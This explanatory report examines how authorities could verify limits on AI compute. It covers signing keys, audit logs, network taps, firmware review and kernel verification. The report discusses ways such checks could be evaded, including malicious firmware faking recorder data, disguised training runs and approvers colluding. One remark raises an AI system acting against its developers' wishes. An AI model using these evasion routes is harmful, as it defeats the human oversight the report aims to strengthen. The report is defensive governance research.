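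Unanimity creates another problem when approvals expire. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, an update might last three months, after which the chip locks. Any one approver could then lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips would gain the most, since it could disable everyone else's.

They propose making it easier to extend the current rules than to change them. A majority of approvers, or even a single approver, could extend an existing approval. If this applied to certificates, admitting a new signer would require every approver's consent, but renewing an existing signer's certificate would require only a few signatures.

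Easy extensions can also help an approver cheat. Once every approver had agreed to stricter rules, one could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three blocs, any two could still collude against the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

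Another safeguard is a baseline that nobody can withdraw. A chip whose approval had expired could still do small computations or run models that the approvers had once accepted as safe. A state that lost its certificates could keep hospitals and businesses running, though not its most advanced research. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions. They also warn that it would be risky, because nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback software without the user's cooperation.

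### When a signature algorithm weakens

Every certificate and log described so far depends on nobody being able to forge a signature without the private key. That assumption has become less safe in 2026 because AI systems have found new attacks on cryptography.

Many signatures use RSA, an algorithm whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures from 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys with less computation. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A Russian news report, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), says that one forgery takes four billion queries and that the computation needed fell by a factor of 3.5.

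If each query is a request to the device that holds the key, a signing service that answered 1,000 requests a second would take 46 days to answer all the queries. A volume limit on the certificate would stop such an attack long before then. The limit would not help against factoring, which needs only the public key.

Experts had stopped recommending 1,024-bit keys years earlier, so these findings mainly threaten old equipment. But TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

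A broader warning came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms, so a chip's owner cannot tell from the statement whether the chip's start-up checks are affected. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They had expected the move to take several years.

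The NSA (2026) had already urged the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems on 2 December to speed up the same change. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency told operators to remove several unapproved algorithms, including some widely used to sign software. It allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. A presidential order from June sets a 2031 deadline for changing digital signatures on the government's most important systems.

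Post-quantum algorithms can also fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Birch writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude found the flaw in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process, and no production system was using it.

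ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is in a much better position, though *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind it without breaking it in practice. According to the joint statement with OpenAI, the newer weaknesses are unrelated to those results and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

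A guarantee processor would be safest if it required two signatures based on different mathematics, such as one using ML-DSA and one using SLH-DSA, a US standard whose security depends only on hash functions. An attacker would have to break both. In a k-of-n system, the approvers could also use different algorithms, which would help if a rival state did not trust American standards. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two earlier American standards.

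### What a mass re-signing would require

Computing the new signatures would be relatively easy. ML-DSA signatures are 4,627 bytes at the highest security level, so signing all 38,000 files in Gai's collection separately would add about 176 megabytes. A vendor could reduce this by putting its files in a Merkle tree and signing only the root. The files would share that signature, and each would also need a proof of about 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. With a hash allowlist, the authority would likewise need only one new signature, for the list itself.

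The chips would be harder to change. Every guarantee processor would need software that can check the new signatures, and it would accept that software only with valid signatures of the old kind. The authority therefore has to send out the update while the old algorithm is still secure. If it waited too long, attackers could forge old signatures and send out their own update.

If a chip's first start-up check is in read-only memory, no update can replace its algorithm, and the owner has to buy new hardware or accept the weakness. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that organisations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection may face "costly hardware replacement". In 2025, Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures for the guarantee processor. Building them in from the start would be much cheaper than adding them later.

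Next, the approvers would create new keys and issue new certificates, and each vendor would sign its current files again. Before re-signing a file, the vendor should compare its hash with a log entry from before the weakness became known, because an attacker might have forged a valid old signature. Without such a log, the vendor would have to rebuild the files from source. Files from companies that had closed or lost their certificates would need a new sponsor, or the jobs that relied on those files would stop.

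During the changeover, vendors would have to attach both kinds of signature to their code so that chips with either old or new software could check it. Updated chips should require the new kind. If they accepted either, an attacker could keep forging the old kind until the authority disabled it.

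## Recording what ran and auditing it later

Hash lists, toolchain signatures and certificates all require a decision before a kernel runs. An authority could instead let any kernel run, keep records that nobody can alter, and examine a sample of them later.

### The case for waiting

A researcher or an AI agent could run a new kernel as soon as it compiled, without waiting for approval. A record can also contain information that a kernel's code lacks. The matrix multiplication kernel in the earlier example was identical in permitted and forbidden runs, but a record of its launches could show how often it ran, in what order and on which data.

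Auditors could also apply rules and methods that did not exist when the code ran. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodically improving the software that looks for forbidden workloads and rerunning it on old logs. A developer who disguised a training run would then have to fool future versions of the software as well as the current one.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell an argument about deterring cheats who need to stay hidden. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If a secret training run is worth 10 units to a state and the penalty is equivalent to losing 40, any chance of detection above one in four should deter it. Auditors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss most of the evidence, as long as they are likely to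 find some of it.

Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sums up the approach as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a similar scheme, with simple recording hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for private checks. It estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, also relies on recording network traffic and repeating some of the computation.

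None of these works argues against approving kernels in particular. Cankaya's examples of possible rules even include approving AI models before anyone uses them. Petrie and Aarne treat logging as one option among several.

### Snapshots of memory

The simplest method in Petrie and Aarne's report takes snapshots of an accelerator's memory at random times. Secure hardware stores a hash of each snapshot, and the developer keeps the snapshot itself. The hash commits the developer to that exact snapshot without revealing the model. In an audit, the developer hands over the snapshots, along with the code and input data that explain how the memory changed from one to the next. An auditor can run the code on one snapshot and check whether it produces the next.

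A system that logs what ran for later auditing is fairly easy to build, but the auditors see the developer's secrets, and skilled engineers might need a long time to rule out a well-disguised violation. Petrie and Aarne suggest opening the logs only after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's black box. Regulators could also receive the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable.

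### Declaring each operation as it runs

Petrie and Aarne would prefer a more detailed record that software could check. The CPU or the accelerator would declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer of data between chips, as it happened. The guarantee processor would check and log each declaration. The log entries would form a computation graph, which traces each block of data back through the operations that produced it. Unlike a declaration made in advance, this log would work for mixture-of-experts models, because it would only have to include the parts of the network that the model used.

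The guarantee processor is too slow to repeat all of the accelerator's work, but it can recompute a random part of each result. A kernel needs about 1.1 trillion operations to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, while checking one entry in the result takes about 16,000. Checking 100 entries would take less than two millionths of the original work and would expose a result that was wrong throughout, but it could easily miss a few wrong entries. The guarantee processor also needs a true reading of the accelerator's memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake readings that pass through several components.

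As a rough estimate, they assume that each accelerator processes 10 kernels a second and that each kernel's description takes 1 kilobyte. The log then grows by 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators working on one job. One accelerator's log would come to less than a gigabyte a day, which is easy to store, but no single device could hold and analyse the graph for the whole job.

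The rate of 10 kernels a second may be far too low. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish the multiplication above in under 3 milliseconds, so it could run about 360 a second. If each record took 1 kilobyte, 100,000 accelerators would produce 36 gigabytes of records a second. Training repeats the same operations many times, so a shorter notation for repeats could probably avoid much of this increase.

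For some rules, the devices don't need the whole graph. To limit the computation behind a model, each guarantee processor could keep a list of the accelerators that had contributed to its data, with a count of operations for each, and attach the list to any data it sent. A single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A added that to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. With separate entries, A can identify 2,000 of the 3,000 operations as its own. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

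A developer could still try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or make the developer wait about three months before using it. A developer who chained ten runs together this way would wait more than two years in total.

They recommend that ambitious research focus on this kind of logging. It would reveal less than a manual audit, be harder to fool than software that guesses what a workload is doing, and restrict developers less than a fixed framework. They estimate that creating the language for declarations and the checks on them would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate kernels into that language would take about 4 more. Quicker methods would be needed in the meantime.

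### Recording the network instead of the chip

Cankaya's draft proposes dividing a data centre into closed groups of machines and putting a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on every link between a group and the outside. This avoids modifying the accelerators. For machines that only run finished models, a group might contain a few hundred accelerators. Each tap captures users' prompts, the model's answers, administrators' commands and the files that the machines load. It hashes the traffic in small pieces without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the verifier, the body that checks compliance. The data centre's operator keeps the original data and a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.

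The hashes leave through an optical fibre with a splitter, a simple glass part that gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier's tap sends nothing else.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and the operator has to supply the data behind them. If it can't, it fails the check. At least three small, isolated clusters inside the operator's facility each compare the data with the hashes, repeat the computation and look for violations. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts another. A result leaves the facility only if the clusters agree, and it normally reveals nothing except which hashes the verifier picked.

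The taps would not capture most kernels, because kernels normally come from the CPU in the same machine. But to repeat a computation exactly, the clusters need any custom kernels it used, along with the model's weights, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. A laboratory would therefore have to submit its private kernels for examination, although they would stay in its own building.

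Other researchers are working on parts of this design. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a tap for the outer boundary of a data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The tap makes the results of hidden work hard to smuggle out, though it does not directly stop the work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry.

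### Critics of the network-tap draft

The taps themselves should be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts them at less than 0.01 per cent of a data centre's cost at the outer boundary, and 0.2 to 1.5 per cent on the much busier links inside.

Readers who commented on Cankaya's draft were more worried about the burden of repeating computations exactly. One argued that a single unpredictable component, such as a custom kernel, could change the results, so operators would have to freeze their software or retest it after every update. Cankaya replied that the common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on the steps before it. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on how models are used, and auditing finished models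 until methods for checking training are ready. The first stage would be of little help to an authority whose main rule limits training.

Another reader pointed out that the system covers only the computers that a state enrols. If a government and its companies can build a data centre without the verifier knowing, clean records from the enrolled computers prove little. Expensive monitoring would also give developers a reason to move their work to unmonitored data centres. Cankaya agrees that the problem is very important but leaves it out of the design. Approving kernels in advance has the same gap for any chip without a guarantee processor.

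Electricity measurements could help find unrecorded work on enrolled machines. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours and fitted a model to its permitted activities, running AI models and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which the GPU was training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. But the method needs a complete recording of the permitted activities. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the declared idle time.

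*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place. The operator also controls the number formats and clock speeds, which affect how much computation a given amount of power can support. Power readings are therefore more useful for choosing which records to audit than for replacing those records.

### What a 1 per cent sample can catch

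Suppose auditors examine 1 per cent of all records, chosen at random, and a violation leaves 300 independent records. Each record has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the audit, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the violation left only 30 records, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

Auditors can also check a fixed number of records instead of a fixed percentage. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, no matter how many records there are. Auditors therefore don't need to do more checks in a larger data centre, but more computing could go undetected there. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 0.1 per cent of the computing power equals 100 chips, which could reach the 10^22 monitoring threshold in about three days.

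These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the violation leaves records, that the operator cannot predict or influence which records the auditors choose, and that the records are independent. If the auditors sampled whole jobs and all 300 records belonged to one job, the chance of catching the violation would be 1 per cent.

They also assume that auditors recognise a violation when they see it. If auditors recognised only one bad record in ten, the 95 per cent would drop to 26 per cent. For AI systems that do not give the same output twice, *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) argues that the main limit is how large a difference the auditor decides to tolerate, so taking more samples would not fix a badly chosen threshold.

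False alarms make a real violation harder to prove. Suppose a data centre produces a million records a day, auditors check 10,000 of them, and 0.1 per cent of honest records look suspicious because of faults or software errors. The auditors would get about ten false alarms a day, and a violation with 300 records would add about three real alarms. A commenter on Cankaya's draft worried that a cheat could hide among such errors until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya acknowledges the difficulty and says the two sides must agree in advance on how to investigate, but the draft gives no procedure.

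### When an audit comes too late

An audit can detect a violation only after it has happened. At the same rate of useful work, 100,000 H100s would reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. By the time auditors examined the records the next morning, the model would be finished, and the laboratory might already have copied it elsewhere.

Deterrence also fails if the cheater no longer cares about getting caught. A state might not care if it expected one model to give it a decisive advantage. Another commenter on the draft noted that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes might not fear later punishment either.

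The authority can limit the damage by making permission to operate depend on audits. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a chip's licence only if auditors have received evidence of compliance. A laboratory that broke the rules or stopped supplying records would lose the use of its chips when the current licence ran out. With three-month licences, though, it could easily finish a seven-hour run before then.

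Firmware is the clearest case for approval in advance, because it can interfere with the recording. According to Petrie and Aarne, one of the processors that manage an NVIDIA GPU has access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. Malicious firmware there might send the recorder harmless data while the chip trained a forbidden model. The hashes would match the false data, so a later audit of those records could not reveal what the chip had run.

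This danger depends on where the recording happens. Cankaya's taps sit outside the machines, so they do not rely on accurate reports from the accelerator's firmware. The taps would need protection of their own, so the draft proposes building them from fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram.

### Approving firmware and auditing kernels

If the chip or its guarantee processor does the recording, the authority could approve firmware before it runs and audit kernels after they run. Baker and colleagues describe the basis for this in their on-chip layer of verification. Secure boot would ensure that a chip started with verified system software, and that software would log the chip's activity for confidential analysis.

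Reviewers would examine each firmware image and the recorder's software, and add their hashes to an allowlist. When a program loaded a kernel, the recorder would hash it and let it run whether or not anyone had approved it. The recorder would also log each launch, and could protect the log against deletion in the same way as a public log of signatures. Auditors would later pick entries at random and ask for the kernels and data behind them. If they found a harmful kernel, the authority could block its hash from then on.

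This division suits how often each kind of code changes. Operators already wait months between firmware updates, but an AI agent may need to run hundreds of new kernels in a day.

The main weakness of recording is that unapproved kernels run on the same chip that supplies the recorder's information. A kernel that exploited a flaw in approved firmware could switch off or falsify the recording. The recorder should therefore send each kernel's hash out of the machine before the kernel starts, so that an attack leaves at least one trace. The authority would also need a quick way to replace faulty firmware.

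With trustworthy firmware, the hybrid can preserve reliable evidence of which kernels ran, but auditors may still struggle to tell what the developer used them for. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how system software with access to the kernels and memory would identify a workload that its developer had deliberately obscured.

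## Who would review the code, and what a review can establish

Whether an authority approves firmware in advance or audits kernels afterwards, a reviewer has to read low-level code and work out what it does. The reviewer could be a government agency, an international body, a private security firm that the authority accredits, the chip vendor or an automated tool. Nobody reviews accelerator kernels for a regulator today, so the comparison below is an inference from how such reviewers work elsewhere.

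| Reviewer | Skills | Access to code | Incentives | Who pays | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Strong on security, probably thin on GPU kernels | Can demand it at home but not abroad | May favour its own country's firms or want their rivals' secrets | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The state, which usually limits claims against itself |
| International body | Would have to recruit or borrow experts | Whatever member states agree to | Pressure from its largest members | Member states | Hardly anyone, since such bodies usually have legal immunity |
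| Accredited private firm | Experienced with firmware | By contract with the vendor | Wants the vendor's repeat business but needs a good reputation | Usually the vendor | The firm, as far as its contract allows |
| Chip vendor | Knows its own code best | Complete for its own code, little for customers' kernels | Wants to sell chips | The vendor | The vendor, through its contracts with customers |
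| Automated tool | Exact on narrow questions | Can run inside the developer's building | None, but developers can exploit its gaps | Whoever runs it | Whoever relies on its result |

A government agency would be a suitable reviewer under a domestic rule but a poor one under an agreement between rival states, because the agencies with the best firmware experts also look for flaws to exploit. China, for example, would be very unlikely to give the NSA the source code of its accelerator firmware. An international body would be easier for both sides to accept, but it would have to borrow many of its experts from member states, and each state might suspect the others' experts of passing secrets to their own governments.

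Vendors already review their own firmware. If the authority relied on those reviews, it would in effect delegate approval to the vendors. Vendors would also be badly placed to review private kernels, since a laboratory that designs its own chips would not want to show its code to NVIDIA. Private firms are the only outsiders in the table that already review data-centre firmware largely for other companies' benefit.

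### How the S.A.F.E. programme reviews firmware

The nearest working model is the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, which began in 2023. The Open Compute Project is an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. The group says that before S.A.F.E., buyers often commissioned a single review when they bought a device, only some customers saw the results, and nobody checked later updates.

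Under S.A.F.E., the vendor chooses a review firm from an approved list, and many customers can use the same review. One aim, according to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, is to reduce the competitive objections that keep vendors from sharing source code. Firms apply to join the list and pay a fee if the project accepts them.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the reviewers' side. It starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack the device and how. If the vendor doesn't have one, the reviewers write it. The vendor supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers.

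The review then has up to three scopes, each including the ones before it. Scope 1 looks for flaws that would let an attacker take over one component. Scope 2 examines how components trust each other. In one device, Kondziela and colleagues found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment, so one could attack the other. Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as voltage attacks on signature checks.

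The reviewers send the vendor a detailed private report. After the vendor has fixed the problems, the reviewers test the fixes and can then write a short public report. For a new firmware version, the vendor describes the changes to the reviewers, who concentrate on those.

IOActive, one of the programme's three founding review firms, describes the short report in more detail on its page *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*. The report is a signed file that identifies the firmware by its hash and scores each remaining flaw, but leaves out the names of functions and modules. An approval authority could copy this format almost unchanged, because it could add the hash directly to an allowlist.

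An authority could not use the result of a S.A.F.E. review as an approval, because nobody passes or fails one. Kondziela and colleagues say the review assures customers only that someone carried it out in a standard way. The programme can endorse firmware with known flaws, as long as the published report lists them. Reviewers can refuse to write the short report if the vendor has withheld too much information, but they can't stop the vendor from selling the product.

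The vendor also decides whether anyone else sees the report. It can delay publication until it has fixed the flaws, or never publish. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the firmware or that the reviewers found serious flaws. To avoid this, an authority would need to choose the reviewer itself and get the full report directly. It could still charge the vendor for the work.

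According to IOActive, Microsoft has required a S.A.F.E. review since 20 October 2025 before it will sign certain start-up software for PCs. Companies need a review, at least at Scope 1, every 12 months, and sooner after a vulnerability or a major change to the code. The reviewer reports its findings, and Microsoft decides whether to sign. An approval authority could divide the work in the same way, so that private firms would not have to make political decisions.

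### Thirty person-days on Caliptra

A published review of Caliptra shows how much work this takes. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small block of hardware and firmware that chip makers build into data-centre chips to check the rest of the firmware. In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review it under S.A.F.E. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on testing, with two more providing oversight and support. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers fixed before the report came out.

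The most serious flaw was in the code that verifies firmware. By interfering with the circuit that computes hashes, a malicious chip could make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image and then load a malicious one. An authority that relied on Caliptra to enforce its approvals would need to know about such a flaw, but would not have learned of it from the hash of the approved image.

Caliptra's developers wrote its firmware in Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors except in blocks that the programmer marks as unsafe. The firmware had hundreds of these blocks. Kisliakov and colleagues say they did not have time to examine them all, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside. While testing the fixes in October, they found another flaw they had missed the first time.

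Secrecy limited the review of Caliptra even though its source code is public. Part of the code follows a specification whose latest draft was available only to members of an industry group, so the reviewers had to work from an older version. Reviewers of proprietary firmware would probably face this problem more often.

Microsoft describes the result of a S.A.F.E. review as a signed statement attesting to a component's quality, but on the first page of its own report, NCC Group accepts no liability for errors and does not guarantee that the findings will prevent a future breach. If an authority wanted to make reviewers pay for their mistakes, the reviewers would presumably charge much more or decline the work. Without that liability, reputation would have to be their main incentive to review carefully. IOActive tells vendors that a report is "only worth the reputation behind it".

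IOActive expects a review of a new release of the same product to need 75 to 90 per cent less code-review effort than the first one. If that applied to all 30 person-days of the Caliptra review, a follow-up would take between 3 and 7.5 person-days. This forecast comes from a company that sells the reviews, and the saving would be smaller if much of the firmware had been redesigned. From January 2027 the programme will require reviewers to use AI alongside their own reading.

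Reviews on this scale are practical for firmware but not for every compiled kernel, so kernel review would have to rely mostly on software.

### Checking a kernel's memory accesses

The simplest useful check is whether a kernel stays within the memory it is allowed to use. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checks this before a kernel loads, using static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Because the analysis works on machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

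The Honeycomb paper gives the example of a kernel in which each thread writes one 4-byte number to a list. A thread is one of the many copies of a kernel that run at once. A launch with 128 blocks of 256 threads has 32,768 threads, which together write at most 131,072 bytes. The analyser calculates each thread's target address as the start of the list plus four times the thread's position. As long as the list starts at least 131,072 bytes before the end of the program's own region of memory, no thread can write past that region. Honeycomb checks the starting address and other launch conditions each time the program launches the kernel.

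The analyser also rejects kernels that use values before setting them, and it allows jumps only to valid points in the code. Honeycomb keeps kernel code in memory that kernels can't write to, so a kernel can't rewrite itself after the check.

Mai and colleagues tested the system on 149 kernels from 23 programs, using an AMD graphics card. No kernel took more than about 30 milliseconds to check. The 73 kernels needed to train a small language model, NanoGPT, took 162 milliseconds in total. Training NanoGPT was no slower than usual, and running another language model, BERT, was 2 per cent slower. Across all the programs, the effect ranged from 11 per cent faster, because of a simpler driver, to 27 per cent slower.

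The analyser could not handle cases where a kernel reads a number from memory and uses it as an address, because it can't know the number in advance. Developers had to add checks for these cases that run with the kernel. NanoGPT needed 44 checks, mainly in sorting kernels that account for less than 0.02 per cent of its running time, while BERT needed none. Developers also had to specify the launch conditions, more than 1,500 of them for NanoGPT, though a script can write many of these.

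Honeycomb is good evidence that software can check ordinary AI kernels for memory safety quickly enough to do so when they are loaded. Checking kernels for NVIDIA's chips would be harder, because the company does not document the chips' machine code. Honeycomb does not check whether a kernel gives the right answer, and Mai and colleagues did not cover attacks that only tie up the GPU.

### Proving that a kernel matches a reference

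A stronger check compares a kernel with a simple program that performs the same calculation. Developers usually run both programs on random numbers and allow for small rounding differences in the results. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a tool that runs both programs on symbols instead of random numbers, then checks whether the resulting formulas are equal.

One of their examples is a kernel from vLLM that rotates pairs of numbers in a language model. For the first output, the correct formula is c·x₀ − s·x₁, where c and s set the angle. The faulty kernel computed c·x₀ − s·x₂ because it paired the wrong numbers. Subtracting the correct formula from the faulty one leaves s·(x₁ − x₂). With s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the difference is 1, which proves that the two programs can give different outputs.

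The tool returns one of three results: equivalent, not equivalent (with an input that shows the difference), or unknown. Vu and Tan applied it to 2,408 kernels from 41 sources and found 82 bugs, of which 76 were new. They judged that testing every possible input would have detected only 47. One kernel added a small constant it should have subtracted, and the error was smaller than the allowance for rounding. Another produced 64 correct results and then wrote 4,032 more past the end of its output.

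Timing errors are even harder to find by testing. In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) look for them in kernels where some threads fetch data while others calculate. If the threads don't wait for each other properly, the result can depend on which finishes first. One attention kernel from the FlashMLA library passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the researchers added a short delay at one point, it failed 637 of them. After they repaired the kernel, it passed every test even with the delay.

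SentryWard checks every possible order of events. It verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations, typically in about 15 seconds each, and flagged 64 for possible errors. The other 20 were neither verified nor flagged. An authority would need experts to review the 84 unverified configurations, because a flag does not prove there is a bug, and the kernel may work on current hardware anyway.

RACER and SentryWard share three limits. They treat numbers as exact, so they do not check whether rounding errors grow too large. They check one set of sizes at a time. They also analyze PTX rather than machine code, so the authority would still have to trust NVIDIA's translation from one to the other.

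Earlier tools cover less. *RACER* reports that Volta, the tool from *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), detected 9 of the 82 bugs, but the comparison included only bugs that RACER had found, so it was bound to favour RACER. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Volta does not support fused kernels and that ProofWright, which uses a language model to write proofs, has so far handled only some of the easiest problems in KernelBench. *RESOLVE* (2026) combines testing with proof. According to Wu and colleagues, it tests how a kernel's threads interact and then proves that a version with less concurrency is correct.

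These equivalence checks all need a trusted reference. For matrix multiplication or attention, the authority could write the reference once and use it to check every variant. Vu and Tan had a language model draft some of their references. A laboratory with a new method would have to supply its own reference, which would reveal the mathematics it most wanted to hide.

### What AI adds to formal proof

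AI has made much larger proofs practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

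*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random data to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into a precise statement that the program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote a proof. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody needs to read them, because a program called a proof checker confirms each step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes.

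This greatly helps an authority that wants to know whether firmware is free of memory errors. A proof covers every instruction the program can reach, whereas reviewers could not examine every unsafe block in Caliptra in thirty person-days. The 123 libraries were for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a complete program on x86, the more complicated design used in most servers.

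GPU kernels are harder to verify because Anthropic's proofs cover programs with a single thread, while a kernel may have thousands. Wu and colleagues have begun to close this gap with TxVerify, in which AI agents help write proofs that PTX kernels are safe, finish running and give correct results. Those proofs still rest on assumptions specific to each kernel, and a reviewer would have to decide whether they were true.

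A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. An approval authority can easily specify that a kernel never writes outside its output, but it is harder to specify that the kernel will not contribute to a forbidden training run, because that depends on what other people do with it.

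### Review by a language model

A language model does not need a formal specification to review code. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a model locally, on the monitored hardware or on a secure machine beside it, to read logs of kernels and usage statistics and look for disguised workloads. The developer could confirm that only the model's verdict left the building.

This kind of reviewer could consider many kernels together, which the proof tools do not. It might detect that the reported memory use did not fit the declared job. It could also explain unfamiliar code to a human expert. But its verdict would be an opinion, and nobody has measured how often it would be right. Petrie and Aarne call for a collection of permitted and forbidden workloads for developing and attacking these classifiers.

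Keeping the model secret would make it harder for developers to disguise code successfully, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep it secret from a determined state, and some agreements would require every party to inspect it. Each side might also worry that the other had trained the model to overlook certain code.

A laboratory might not want to reveal its real workload to prove that an alarm was false. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead construct a small, harmless example that triggers the same alarm. That would show that the model makes mistakes, but not that it made one in this case.

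For now, a language model would be most useful for choosing what human experts should examine. S.A.F.E. is taking this approach, and IOActive says its experts sort through what the AI finds.

### Why reviewing one kernel cannot establish compliance

Better reviewers and better proofs would make approvals more reliable, but a kernel's approval would still not be evidence that its user is obeying a limit on AI training. The argument for this has three premises, each open to some objection.

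The first premise is that memory safety and equivalence are properties of a single kernel. Honeycomb and RACER support this, since they check a kernel from its code and launch conditions, without information about which model is running. But these properties can still depend on other code. Vu and Tan found a kernel that added its result to whatever was already in memory, so it was correct only if something else had first set that memory to zero. A reviewer can state this condition, which the guarantee processor or the host software would then have to enforce.

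The second premise is that training and inference are ways of using many kernels together. In Honeycomb's tests, for example, the analyser accepted the kernels for running BERT and, with some added checks, those for training NanoGPT. It was right to accept both sets of kernels because both were safe.

Checking submissions for training kernels would catch only honest or careless developers, because approved kernels can be combined for unapproved ends. Some kernels may seem plainly intended for training, and library developers often label those that compute error signals "backward". The limit would remain even if an authority used an equivalence checker to compare each submission with a list of formulas used in training, which would keep developers from hiding a kernel by renaming it.

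According to the third premise, total scale depends on the number of launches and the number of chips. A review can help measure it, because a reviewer can work out how many operations one launch performs if the sizes are fixed, as in the earlier example of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Petrie and Aarne mention scanning kernel code as one way for a guarantee processor to count operations. If the reviewer certified the number of operations per launch, the processor could multiply it by the number of launches and enter the result in the list of counts that the chips share. The count would then be the evidence of compliance, and the review would make it more accurate.

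If the three premises hold, a more skilled reviewer could not fill the gap by studying the kernel longer, because the missing information is in the launches, the data and the connections between chips.

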